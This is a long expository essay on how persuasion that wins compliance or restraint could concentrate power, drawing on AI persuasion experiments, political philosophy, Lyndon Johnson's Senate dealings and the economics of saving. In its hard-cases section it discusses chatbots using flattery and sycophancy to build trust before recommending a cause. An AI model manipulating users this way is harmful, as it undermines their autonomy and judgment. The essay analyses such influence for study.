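# Persuasion at scale: how winning compliance or restraint from others could concentrate power

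## What persuasion is, and how it differs from paying, forcing and deceiving

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, without force or payment. Charities, churches, advertisers, governments and political campaigns all depend on it, and AI chatbots can now do it too. A persuader can be a person, an organisation or an AI system. Researchers and AI developers have warned that a persuader able to move very many people cheaply might gain a great deal of power. Whether they are right depends partly on what people do under such influence.

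The leader of a movement with ten thousand members might ask them to work for the cause every Saturday without pay and to live on half their wages. A member who turns up on Saturday shows compliance, which means doing what a persuader asks, whether or not one's beliefs have changed. A member who moves to a smaller flat and stops eating out shows restraint, which means consuming less than one otherwise would because of persuasion. Restraint on request is also a kind of compliance, but it is worth naming separately because the persuader gains from it differently. Saturday work gives the leader labour, while living on less leaves money and goods unused, which benefits the leader only if some of them reach the movement or become available for things it wants. Restraint may not feel like a sacrifice, because some members will stop wanting the bigger flat. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preference"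 for a want that has shrunk to fit what a person can get or has learned to expect.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested something like this on a small scale in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. AI models talked with British adults about one of eight real petitions and the organisation behind it. Participants could then click a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation, and could give it part of a cash bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about a neutral subject, they made 2.3 more clicks on average and gave about 8 pence more. The extra clicks came partly from one petition, on child poverty, and without it the effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant. The donation is also only loosely related to restraint, since the researchers recorded what people gave and not what they later went without.

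### Payment, threats and argument

The leader has other ways to fill the hall on Saturday. One is exchange: getting someone to act by giving them something in return, such as a wage. Another is coercion: getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off. (Some philosophers also count physical force, such as locking the doors, as coercion. The narrower sense is more useful for influence that works through speech.)

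Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* describes a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they agree. Both can have the same logical form, "I will do C if, and only if, you do A." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* illustrates the difference with a robber and a travel salesman, who both want money. A passer-by who refuses the robber gets hurt, which does not normally happen to people who keep their wallets. A customer who refuses the salesman gets no holiday, but is no worse off than before.

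Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer therefore depends on the baseline against which one measures "worse off", and people can disagree about that baseline. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick thought it was a threat, because the slave would prefer the moral baseline to the usual one. The same difficulty would arise if the movement's leader announced that only members who work on Saturdays may stay in the communal house. Whether that is a threat would depend on whether members have a claim to their rooms or are given them as a favour.

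Deception, unlike payment or force, usually takes place within what looks like ordinary persuasion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion changes beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation changes them by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) instead reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and so excludes manipulation. The wider definition is more practical for judging how much influence a persuader has, because both rational persuasion and manipulation can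 change minds and most real appeals mix them. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body.

They also separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. On their account, manipulation always involves harm from the process and rational persuasion does not, but either can have a harmful outcome. This matters for questions of power because a leader who persuaded everyone to hand over half their wages, by sound argument alone, would still control that money.

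### Three hard cases

Suppose the leader's appeal contains only true sentences about wells dug and children fed, and leaves out that a third of the money goes on offices. El-Sayed and colleagues list such cherry-picking among their mechanisms of persuasion, because it draws attention away from facts that may matter more, and they place it in a group with an intermediate risk of harm, below outright deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) also allows that accurate information can manipulate through the choice of what to include. Yet barristers and election candidates routinely argue one-sidedly, and few people would call all of it manipulation. Their audience knows that they are partisans and expects to hear from the other side. Counter-persuasion, meaning rivals' efforts to push the same audience the other way, partly makes up for the lack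 of balance in each case. A reasonable test for manipulation is whether the listener takes the partial case for the whole one. By that test, the same leaflet could be fair at a public debate and manipulative inside a movement whose members never meet a critic.

A warning that may also be a threat is harder to classify. The US Supreme Court considered such warnings in *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co* (1969). The president of the Sinclair Company, one of several employers in the case, had spoken and written to employees before a vote on whether to have a union. The federal labour board found that his messages gave the impression that a union victory could lead the company to close the plant or move its weaving work elsewhere. The Court held that an employer may predict such consequences if the prediction rests on objective fact and concerns probable events beyond the employer's control. An employer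 may also tell employees about a decision to close that management has already made. The Court agreed with the board that Sinclair's messages amounted to a threat of retaliation.

Nozick looked at the employer's reasons instead. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on his work, distinguishes three cases. An employer who would rather stay in business, but commits to closing in order to frighten the voters, is making a threat. An employer who would close anyway, and says so purely to inform, is giving a warning. The disputed case is an employer who would close anyway but announces it to swing the vote. The motive explains the announcement, not the closure, which inclines Nozick towards calling it a warning, though critics can reply that an announcement made to change behaviour functions as a threat. Either way, the test is who controls the bad outcome. "The shelter will close unless you give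 more" is a warning if the landlord has raised the rent. If the shelter's leader is holding back reserves that would keep it open, it looks much more like coercion.

A chatbot might admire everything its user says and, some weeks later, recommend a cause to support. El-Sayed and colleagues discuss flattery, which is insincere praise, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to adjust its answers to the user's views whether or not those views are correct. Both build trust, which can make a good argument more persuasive as easily as a bad one, so El-Sayed and colleagues again assign an intermediate risk. Praise that misleads people about the quality of their ideas seems a clear enough case of manipulation, but deserved praise is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists charm first among manipulative tactics, but also notes that theories that treat manipulation as trickery have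 trouble explaining why charm belongs there.

A chatbot may also influence someone without anyone having intended it. Persuasion normally involves a speaker who wants to change the listener's mind, but Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, drop that requirement for AI systems. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in conversation that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, although Google had no wish to convince him of that. The definitions from El-Sayed and colleagues also depend on what a model's output is likely to do to people. Focusing on likely effects seems right for measuring influence, but less obviously right for assigning blame, which belongs with the wider question of when influence violates autonomy.

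### Attitudes, intentions and actions

An attitude is how favourably someone regards a thing, an intention is what they say they will do, and an action is what they do. Someone can come to believe in a cause, promise to turn up on Saturday, and then not go. Burtell and Woodside use an older distinction from the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, who defined an opinion as a person's usual answer to a specific question and an attitude as an inclination to approach or avoid something. By those definitions, much of what researchers now call attitude change is opinion change, because they measure it by asking a question.

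The petition experiments measured willingness to sign separately from signing. After the conversation, participants said whether they wished to sign. Those who did could go to a separate website, and the researchers counted them as having signed only if they entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and pressed a button. In the larger of the two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

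The distinction matters because the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing (r = 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Across eight persuasion strategies in the other experiment, the correlation was not statistically significant (r = 0.18). Telling a model to pack in facts about the issue worked well on attitudes but produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies. The researchers suggest that the two tasks involve different people. Attitudes moved mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had, an effect political scientists would call mobilisation.

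This result is tentative because it comes from comparing a small number of conditions, and the eight strategies produced similar numbers of signatures, which would make a correlation hard to detect. It also does not show that changing a person's mind has no bearing on what that person does. But it is a good reason not to infer compliance from a survey of opinions. The leader of an established movement may have little need to change anyone's mind, because its members already believe.

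### How experiments measure persuasion

The usual design is simple. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked participants how far they agreed with a statement about British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigned each person at random to a text conversation with an AI persuader, with a human persuader, or with an AI that chatted about something neutral. Afterwards everyone rated the statement again. The people in the neutral chat form the control group, and the effect of persuasion is a subtraction:

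effect = average score after persuasion − average score in the control group

If the averages are 58 and 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, apart from chance differences, so a gap at the end is evidence that the conversation caused it. Comparing against the control group also removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as people shifting their answers just because they were asked twice. Researchers also adjust for each person's starting score, which makes the estimate more precise.

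An average effect of 8 percentage points could mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in ten moved by 80 points and the rest did not move. The meaning of a percentage point also depends on the outcome. For signing a petition, 8 points is eight extra signatures per hundred people. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, where each participant could give away any part of a £1 bonus, it is eight extra pence per person.

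Participants in these studies receive money, but the control group receives the same amount, so the difference between the groups comes from persuasion rather than payment. The money gets participants' attention, which a persuader outside a study has to get some other way.

Durability is how much of an effect remains weeks or months later. Researchers measure it by questioning the same people again, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in September 2026, up to ten months after some of the conversations. Superhuman persuasion means persuasive ability above that of the best humans. This could mean beating skilled people by a few points on average, or it could mean being able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. The experiments have found the first in text conversation, but they are not evidence of the second.

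### Scale and power

Persuasion at scale is persuasion that reaches very many people at a low cost per person. Broadcasting and print achieved this long ago, but they gave everyone much the same message. Conversations could not reach as many people as cheaply, because each one took up a persuader's time. The professional canvassers in the donation experiment earned £140 an hour, a rate set high to attract and motivate them. The typical conversation lasted ten minutes, so the canvasser's time cost about £23 per person.

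A conversational AI model removes this limit in two ways. First, it writes faster. Championship-level debaters took about 95 seconds to produce a 54-word reply, while the AI models averaged 294 words in under a second. Second, an operator can run many copies at once, each answering a different person. Burtell and Woodside note that a companion chatbot can fit a sponsor's message to the person it is talking to, while a celebrity cannot film a separate advertisement for every customer.

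Cheap words do not make the whole business cheap. Someone still has to get the person into the conversation, and many who take part will not change their minds. Cost per person reached is therefore a different quantity from cost per person persuaded:

cost per person persuaded = cost per person reached ÷ share of those reached who change

If reaching a person costs $2 and one in 25 of those reached is persuaded, each persuaded person costs $50. Simon reports that Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimate the cost of AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the expense of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. By that estimate, AI saves a quarter to a half, much less than the collapse in the price of writing would suggest.

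Power here means the ability to get others to act as one wishes or to decide how resources are used. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, counts manipulation as a form of power, alongside persuasion, coercion and physical force. Power becomes more concentrated when a few actors come to control a growing share of decisions or resources. More persuasion does not necessarily have this effect. If a thousand small charities win donors from one another, control stays about as dispersed as before. Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. The best systems might go mainly to actors who are already rich and powerful. Or everyone might have equal access, but influence would still flow to the companies that build and control the models, because they can decide which positions the models will argue for.

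## Why the compliance of others is a source of power

Rulers need other people to collect taxes, guard borders and run courts. Several political thinkers have concluded that a ruler's power comes from the ruled, who can withdraw it. If these thinkers are right, someone who persuaded enough people, or the right people, to comply could become powerful without starting out with an army or a fortune.

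### Rulers, guards and opinion

Étienne de La Boétie, a French law student, asked around 1550 in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (English translation 1942) why whole nations put up with a tyrant "who has no other power than the power they give him". La Boétie reasoned that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he depends on some of his subjects to spy on and beat the others. He concluded that a people could bring down a tyrant without attacking him if they stopped serving him, much as a fire goes out when nobody adds wood.

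He thought that people first submit because of force or deception, and that their children then obey out of habit, having known nothing else. He also saw a danger in gratitude. It is reasonable, he wrote, to give up some comfort for someone we love who deserves it. But a people that thanks a good protector by granting him special powers also gives him the means to do harm.

Two centuries later the Scottish philosopher David Hume extended the argument to wages and threats. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he observed that force is always on the side of the governed, so governors have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant three beliefs: that the government is useful, that it has a right to rule, and that people have a right to their property. Fear and the hope of reward also keep people obedient, but Hume called them secondary. A would-be ruler can promise jobs only if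 people expect him to have jobs to give. And one man can hurt very few people with his own fists, so subjects fear him mainly because they expect others to carry out his orders to punish them.

An obvious objection is that a ruler needs only a loyal armed minority. Hume partly agreed. A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, he wrote, but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". The objection does seem to defeat La Boétie's stronger claim, since unarmed people who stop serving may simply get killed. It leaves a weaker claim standing, which is that somebody with weapons has to comply. La Boétie himself remarked that more Roman emperors died at the hands of their own archers than escaped danger with their guards' help. A persuader who wanted political control might therefore do better to win over a few thousand soldiers than several million civilians. (Machines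 that could do the soldiers' work would weaken even this version of the argument.)

People may also obey a ruler because they cannot coordinate, even if nearly all of them want the ruler gone. Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* that almost all governments began in conquest or usurpation rather than consent. A bold man leading a faction, he wrote, can rule a people a hundred times more numerous than his supporters if he stops his enemies from learning how many they are. Even his helpers may want him gone, but none of them knows what the others intend.

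Suppose that all ten thousand members of a movement want to leave, but each will go only if at least two thousand others go too, because someone who leaves alone loses their friends and their home. If everyone guesses that only a hundred would go, everyone stays. The leader then has the compliance of all ten thousand, even though none of them is loyal. If the members found out that the others also wanted to leave, they could all be gone within a day.

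People can therefore safely follow La Boétie's advice to stop serving only if they act together. A leader who can convince each person that the others will keep obeying does not have to convince anyone that he deserves obedience. Hume's "opinion" has to include people's opinions about each other, which are easier to control for someone who also controls how people communicate.

### Charisma and the shaping of wants

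La Boétie and Hume explain why a ruler needs compliance, but say less about how someone without an office could gain it. The German sociologist Max Weber described one way, which is charisma. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that a person can carry out their will despite resistance, on whatever basis. He defined authority more narrowly, as cases where people obey because they regard the command as legitimate. That legitimacy can rest on legal rules, tradition, or charisma, which Weber defined as a quality that leads others to treat someone as having supernatural or at least exceptional powers.

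A charismatic leader can obtain labour and money without wages or taxes. In Weber's pure case, the leader has no salaried officials. Disciples live with the leader on voluntary gifts, or on plunder if the leader is a warlord, and they regard following as a duty. But if the leader fails for long, and above all if the followers stop benefiting, the leader will probably lose this authority. Chinese emperors, for example, had to do public penance after floods and droughts, and might even have to abdicate.

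Weber did not count skill in discussion as authority. Winning an argument influences one decision, whereas someone with authority can expect people to carry out later orders too, whatever they are. Measured effects of persuasion, such as the extra petition signatures that Hackenburg and colleagues found, are influence over single decisions, and turning that influence into standing obedience would take a further step.

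A common objection is that charisma may not be the leader's own power. Weber himself wrote that recognition by the followers is decisive. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) goes further and treats charismatic authority as a social status that comes more from that recognition than from the leader's magnetism. In *Reviving Meta-personal charisma in Max Weber*, Barisione finds in Weber's texts the idea that certain situations activate charisma, and that it can belong to institutions and roles as well as to people. On these readings, calling a leader charismatic means that she has devoted followers but doesn't explain how she got them. Even a very eloquent persuader could then attract no followers if the circumstances were wrong.

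Weber's definition of power mentions resistance, but the political theorist Steven Lukes thought that the most effective power may never meet any. He was responding to a debate among American political scientists. Robert Dahl had studied decisions in New Haven to see whose preferences won, and had found that different groups won on different issues. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that powerful people can also keep complaints off the agenda, so that no decision comes up. Lukes (2004), in *Power*, added that a person can also have power over others by shaping what they want, through control of information, through the mass media or through upbringing. He suggested that this was "the supreme exercise of power", because it prevents the conflict from arising.

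If Lukes is right, looking only for people who give in against their will would miss much of a persuader's power, especially the power to win restraint. Someone who never wants a larger share does not ask for one, so nobody has to refuse them.

It is hard for an observer to tell whether a contented population has had its wants shaped or is just content. In a later encyclopedia entry, Lukes (2012) discusses two other explanations of why people submit quietly. The anthropologist James Scott, drawing on studies of slavery, serfdom and prison camps, argued that subordinate people mostly pretend to consent and express their dissent where their masters cannot hear it. Jon Elster's explanation is adaptive preference. Lukes accepts that the powerful can encourage it, but it can also happen without anyone intending it.

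Lukes maintained that claims about people's real interests are hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. One sort of evidence would be what people do when their circumstances change. People who were only pretending to consent should rebel as soon as the guards leave, and those who had adapted to having little should start to want more when they can get it. Neither test is decisive, because an implanted want might also fade when conditions change. Still, the differences matter a good deal to the persuader, because people who feign consent need constant supervision, while those who share the leader's aims will work for them unwatched.

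### Lyndon Johnson's deals

Great persuaders may mostly find actions that others have good reason to take anyway, rather than words that make people act against their better judgment. Any two people may have only a few useful deals to make with each other, but someone who knows what everybody wants can also arrange deals among third parties. In a chamber of 96 members, the size of the US Senate in the mid-1950s, each senator has 95 possible partners, but a broker who knows what they all want can search 96 × 95 ÷ 2 = 4,560 pairs. Those who gain from the resulting trades have a reason to stay on good terms with the broker.

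The political scientist Richard Neustadt thought of presidents in a similar way. History News Network summarises his view as "the power to persuade is the power to bargain", by trading favours or the promise of them. This stretches the word "persuasion", since giving a favour for a vote is an exchange. A broker's work is partly exchange and partly persuasion. If he truthfully tells one senator that another would like to swap committee seats, he contributes only information, and the senators trade with each other.

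Lyndon Johnson, who led the Senate's Democrats from 1953 to 1961 and later became president, is a good test case for this view. According to the U.S. Senate's *Lyndon B. Johnson*, the two Democrats who led before him struggled to keep the party united, and both lost their seats. Johnson made himself the Senate's central figure. Time's profile *Sense & Sensitivity* credited him with "knowing each Senator as well as that Senator knows himself". He also guaranteed every Democratic senator at least one important committee seat, which left many new senators in his debt, according to the Constitutional Rights Foundation.

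A lunch between President Johnson and Senator Harry Byrd in January 1964 went much as the deal-making view would predict. Byrd, who chaired the Finance Committee and disliked large budgets, was holding up a tax cut that Johnson wanted. *LBJ Champions the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (Gittinger and Fisher, 2004) quotes an aide who was at the table. Johnson told Byrd that he was trying to be frugal and that Byrd was his inspiration, then asked what would happen if the budget, rumoured to be $107 billion to $109 billion, came in below $100 billion. Byrd said the committee might then act on the tax cut. The flattery may have helped, but Byrd was also getting a smaller budget.

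Johnson's most famous deal is less certain. In 1957 he steered the first civil rights law since Reconstruction through the Senate. According to Gittinger and Fisher, he did so by arranging a trade in which western senators would help to weaken the bill and southerners would vote for a dam at Hells Canyon in the north-west. The main concession was a right to jury trial for people accused of violating the law. This protected white defendants, because all-white southern juries would not convict them.

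The historian Irwin Gellman disputes this in *Robert Caro Gives LBJ More Credit than He Deserves* (2015). He found no record from the time of such a deal, and Frank Church, the Idaho senator who co-sponsored the jury amendment, later denied any exchange of favours. A House subcommittee had also blocked the dam bill two weeks before the Senate voted on the amendment, so a western senator would have been trading his vote for a stalled project. But *Time* reported in 1957 that southern Democrats had offered northern Democrats a swap involving the dam. That offer came earlier, when the Senate was deciding where to send the civil rights bill, and the report attributes it to the southerners, not Johnson. Somebody was probably trading favours, but this evidence doesn't show that Johnson arranged the whole bargain.

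A more basic objection is that Johnson got his way through threats and favours, so his career is weak evidence about persuasion. He ran the party's policy committee and its caucus, and he put an ally in charge of the committee that helped fund and elect Democratic senators. He could speed up a senator's bill or delay it. Even the best-known description of his manner, by the reporters Rowland Evans and Robert Novak, lists "the hint of threat" alongside tears, flattery and jokes. A senator might have given in mostly because he wanted a good committee seat.

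But some of what Johnson did was ordinary persuasion. In December 1963 a hostile chairman was refusing to hold hearings on a new civil rights bill. Johnson telephoned Katharine Graham, the publisher of the *Washington Post*, and suggested that the paper ask members of Congress, in print, why they opposed a hearing. He also wanted Republicans to be reminded that theirs was the party of Lincoln. This appeal offered Republicans only consistency with their own history, although the prospect of appearing on the front page added some pressure.

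Two comparisons help to separate Johnson's skill from the power of his office. His predecessors as leader achieved little in the same position, which suggests that skill mattered. But they also had a harder task, because they were trying to pass a Democratic president's controversial programme, while Johnson could cooperate with a Republican president when it suited him. The second comparison is with Johnson himself in 1961, after he had become vice president. His successor as leader proposed that he chair the Senate Democrats' meetings, but senators he had led for years protested, and he rarely attended afterwards. They objected to mixing the executive with the legislature, so this is not a clean test of his persuasiveness either. When he became president, his influence over Congress returned. Most likely, he needed both an unusual knowledge of what people wanted and an office that let him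 act on it.

### Whether exceptional persuaders exist

Johnson is one of the best candidates for an extraordinarily persuasive person, and even his case is ambiguous. Sceptics think such people may not exist. A gifted persuader should succeed in one setting after another, just as a strong chess player beats new opponents wherever she plays. Famous leaders mostly rise once, in one country and at one moment, which is also what we would see if they had been lucky in their timing. Sceptics also argue that hypnosis, which looks like words overpowering the will, works on people who want it to work.

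Research on American presidents has reached similar conclusions. A political scientist writing for OUPblog reports that even the "great communicators" rarely move the public towards their position, and that the public often moves against them. The same post reports no systematic evidence that presidents can reliably persuade members of Congress. The White House Transition Project's *Potential of Presidential Leadership* (2020) makes the same case and concludes that successful presidents recognise and exploit opportunities they did not create.

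In an informal experiment from 2025, described in *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a man who writes a newsletter for the play-money prediction market Manifold opened a market on whether users could persuade him to settle it as "yes". He promised to try very hard to settle it as "no" and thought he had about an 80% chance of holding out, but he gave in at the end of the month.

Pledges of about $4,000 to charity did much to sway him, which is closer to exchange than to persuasion. He also says he did not want to be impossible to persuade, since that would have made the exercise pointless. One man's experience in a game is weak evidence, but it suggests that a person can sincerely announce an intention to resist and still be fairly willing to be persuaded. In the game, the harder one side pressed him, the harder users with the opposite stake pressed back.

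Political careers offer few chances to repeat a success, so a short list of repeat winners is weak evidence against skill. Johnson also did better than the sceptics' account suggests. He won the leadership of a club for congressional staff, then a House seat, then the leadership of the Senate's Democrats and a landslide presidential election. But these were all American political contests. He also lost a Senate race in 1941 and the presidential nomination in 1960, and he reached the Senate in 1948 by only 87 votes. His record seems compatible with both a lot of skill and a lot of luck.

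The findings about the public mostly concern speeches, in which a president says the same thing to everyone while opponents say the opposite. They reveal little about what a gifted persuader can do in a private conversation with someone she knows well. The finding about Congress is harder to dismiss, because presidents do talk to its members privately. Even there, persuading only one or two members may change the result, because majorities can be as small as the single vote Johnson had when he became majority leader in 1955.

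The point about willing subjects may matter least for power, because a persuader who can choose the audience doesn't need to persuade the unwilling. If one person in a thousand is ready to devote themselves to a cause, an appeal to ten million people can reach ten thousand who are ready. The persuader's talent may lie mostly in spotting who is ready and when, and the research on presidents doesn't rule out such a talent.

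Overall, the case for people who are much better than others at influencing a particular institution or audience looks fairly strong. The case for people who can talk almost anyone into almost anything looks weak. (Whether AI systems could exceed this human range is a separate debate.)

### Time, reach and lieutenants

Even the most gifted human persuaders have limited time. If the leader of a movement with ten thousand members spent ten minutes alone with each of them, it would take her about 1,670 hours, or 42 forty-hour weeks. By the end, the first members would have gone most of a year without another conversation with her.

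Influence also wears out with use. Hume noted that the British crown had great sway over parliamentary elections, which then came once in seven years. He thought no amount of skill, popularity or money could have sustained that influence if the crown had tried to win the people over on every vote. Lyndon Johnson had the same worry in 1965, shortly after his landslide. In the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress' *Democratic Majority*, he tells his staff that "Every day I use power, I have less power left," so they must get his bills passed at once.

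Johnson's methods did not extend easily to larger groups either. Evans and Novak describe him pressing his face almost against his target's and answering objections before the other person could raise them, which a speaker can hardly do to a crowd. In the 1958 elections the Senate's Democrats grew from 49 to 65, and Johnson found the larger group harder to hold together. His former aide Harry McPherson recalled the revolt that followed. Each of the rebels had accepted favours from Johnson, who had helped one of them, William Proxmire, get a seat on the Agriculture Committee. McPherson (1986) attributed the revolt partly to outside groups that did not want Johnson to become president, and partly to senators who "don't really want to yield all their autonomy" to a leader.

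A persuader who wants to reach more people has to work through others. After a heart attack in 1955, Johnson spent long periods at his ranch in Texas and relied on the Democrats' secretary, Bobby Baker, to delay legislation until he could return. La Boétie thought that every tyrant depends on such helpers. In his account, five or six people influence the ruler directly, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand hold posts under the six hundred. So each of the six answers for a hundred people, and each of the six hundred for ten. Because nobody in the chain has to persuade very many others, it can reach far more people than one person could alone.

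But the people in it have their own aims. They joined for a share of the proceeds, and La Boétie wrote that the innermost six manage their chief so well that he has to answer for their misdeeds as well as his own. Weber thought a regime is unstable when only material interest holds its staff together, which is one reason rulers try to make their helpers believe in them too. They do not always succeed, and according to La Boétie, their closest favourites killed most ancient tyrants.

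## How other people's lower consumption can benefit a persuader

Followers who live on less help their leader only if the money or goods they leave unused reach her. Their restraint might make a scarce good cheaper for her, or leave her more of something that people share without paying. They might also give or lend her the money they save. Some of these would help her far more than others, as a small example with made-up numbers illustrates.

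### Ten people and a hundred units

Ten people live on a harvest of 100 units of food a year. Each has an income of 10 and spends all of it on food, so the price is 1 and everyone gets 10 units. One of them persuades the other nine to spend only 5 each. Total spending falls to 55. If the sellers still want to sell the whole harvest, the price has to fall to 55 ÷ 100 = 0.55, and the persuader's 10 buys about 18 units.

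The nine have halved their spending, but food is cheaper for them too, so each still gets 5 ÷ 0.55, or about 9 units. The sellers lose more because they take in 55 instead of 100, so a persuader who owned the farm would want people to eat more.

If the nine give her their unspent 45, she has 55 to spend. Total spending is back at 100 and the price is back at 1, so she gets 55 units and each of the nine gets 5.

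A loan also gives her 55 units now, but she then owes 45. If the lenders charge no interest and she repays 5 a year for nine years, she has 5 a year left for food. Over the ten years she gets 55 + (9 × 5) = 100 units, the same as if she hadn't borrowed, and any interest would leave her with less. So the loan only brings her consumption forward. It can still make her powerful if she needs a lot at once, as governments did when they sold war bonds, or if she buys something that earns more than the interest.

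The fall in price depended on a fixed harvest. If farmers can grow more or less food at a constant cost of 1 per unit, they respond to the lower spending by growing only 55 units. The price stays at 1 and the persuader gets her usual 10.

| What the nine do with half their income | Price | Persuader's units | Units for each of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend it, as before | 1.00 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep it, with a fixed harvest | 0.55 | 18.2 | 9.1 |
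| Keep it, with supply at constant cost | 1.00 | 10 | 5 |
| Give it to the persuader | 1.00 | 55 | 5 |
| Lend it to the persuader | 1.00 | 55, with a debt of 45 | 5, with 5 owed to them |

The supply of most goods is partly flexible, and producers can usually adjust it more over years than over weeks. The price effect should be largest where supply is hard to adjust, as with land in the middle of a city or electricity on one cold evening.

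Even with a fixed supply, lower prices are a poor way for one ordinary buyer to get rich. If she persuades everyone else to halve their spending, the price falls by at most half, so the money that used to buy her 10 units can never buy more than 20, however many people she persuades. Suppose ten thousand people share a harvest of 100,000 units equally, and then everyone but her spends half as much. She gets just under 20 units, compared with about 50,000 if the others give her the money they save and she spends it on the harvest.

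The lower price also benefits the people she fails to persuade. If she persuades only three of the nine, the price falls to 0.85, and she and the remaining six each get 11.8 units. A larger buyer gains more. If a company spends 50 on the original harvest and households spend the other 50, persuading the households to halve their spending lowers the price to 0.75 and increases what the company gets from 50 units to about 67.

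Some resources have no price. Suppose the 100 units are fish in a lake where anyone may fish. If the nine catch 5 each instead of 10, they leave another 45 in the water, and the persuader can catch 55 without anyone giving her anything. But a stranger with a boat can take those fish too. And if the fish stay in the lake and breed, all ten people may share the gain next year. The persuader gains an advantage only if she can take more than other people and they can't or won't match her catch.

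### Thrift and other people's incomes

The example so far leaves out where people's incomes come from. In *A Treatise on Money* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes told a similar story about a community that grows and eats only bananas, which rot within a week or two. A "Thrift Campaign" urges people to spend less of their income on bananas, but nobody uses the savings to plant more.

In Holt's encyclopedia entry *Banana Parable*, the price then falls and living becomes cheaper, which at first looks like good news. But the growers are still paying the old wages, so they lose as much money as the public has saved. They cut wages or dismiss workers, people have less to spend, and the economy sinks into a recession.

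The same thing could happen to the ten. If they earn their living by growing the food and share the revenue equally, the campaign cuts each person's income from 10 to 5.5 the following year. If the nine go on spending 5, the persuader's 5.5 buys about 11 units, barely more than she had before the campaign. Cheap food helps her much more if her income comes from somewhere else.

Keynes's story depends on nobody investing the savings. His opponent Friedrich Hayek believed that markets bring saving and investment into line unless bad monetary policy or some other distortion interferes. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, made a related point about AI on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2026. He considered a scenario in which automation moves income to rich owners who already have all they want, and the economy shrinks. Imas thought this improbable because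 the owners would have to both stop wanting to spend and leave the money uninvested.

A sudden wave of thrift probably fits Keynes's account better than a slow change in habits does. But if people invest what they save, the persuader has a different problem, which is that the savers will own the investments.

### The savers may end up richer than the persuader

People who spend less and save the difference get richer, at least compared with people who spend everything. In *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936), Keynes described saving as "a two-sided affair". A saver wants to own something, and it need not be newly produced, so someone else may have to part with an existing asset. If the nine want to buy land with their savings and the persuader is living beyond her means, she may be the one who sells it to them.

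Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, had worked out where this could lead. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, imagined families that live for ever and differ in how impatient they are. Let r be the interest rate and ρ the rate at which a family discounts future enjoyment, so that a higher ρ means more impatience. Marginal utility is the enjoyment that a little extra spending would bring, and it falls as people spend more. A family that plans its spending as well as it can will satisfy

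growth rate of marginal utility = ρ − r

If the interest rate is higher than a family's impatience, the family saves now and spends more later. If its impatience is higher, its spending shrinks over time as it uses up its capital and then borrows as much as anyone will lend. Ramsey concluded that society would settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

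No family's patience stays exactly the same for ever, so the real division would be less stark. But persuading people to show restraint is a bit like lowering their ρ. By Ramsey's reasoning, a leader who preaches thrift while living in luxury helps her followers into the upper class and moves herself towards the lower one.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think AI could bring about an extreme version of this. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, first explain why it has not happened already. Capital (machines, buildings and so on) has needed workers to use it, and an extra hammer is worth little if nobody has a free hand. So when the rich accumulated more capital, the return on it fell and wages rose, which limited how far they could pull ahead. (Other people's saving therefore does a wage-earning persuader some good, though no more than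 it does any other worker.)

Under full automation, by which they mean that machines can make every good and service or a close substitute and that capital is abundant, production no longer depends on free hands. Extra machines stay useful as they multiply, and almost all income goes to their owners. Trammell and Patel estimate that even if everyone then saved and invested in the same way, income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95. (The Gini coefficient runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. The highest on record for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.)

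But they expect the gap to keep growing, because people would not all save in the same way. Nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started out richest, were most patient, took roughly the right amount of risk, and could bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing the same. Someone who went on a spending spree could essentially never recover, because they would have no wages to start again with.

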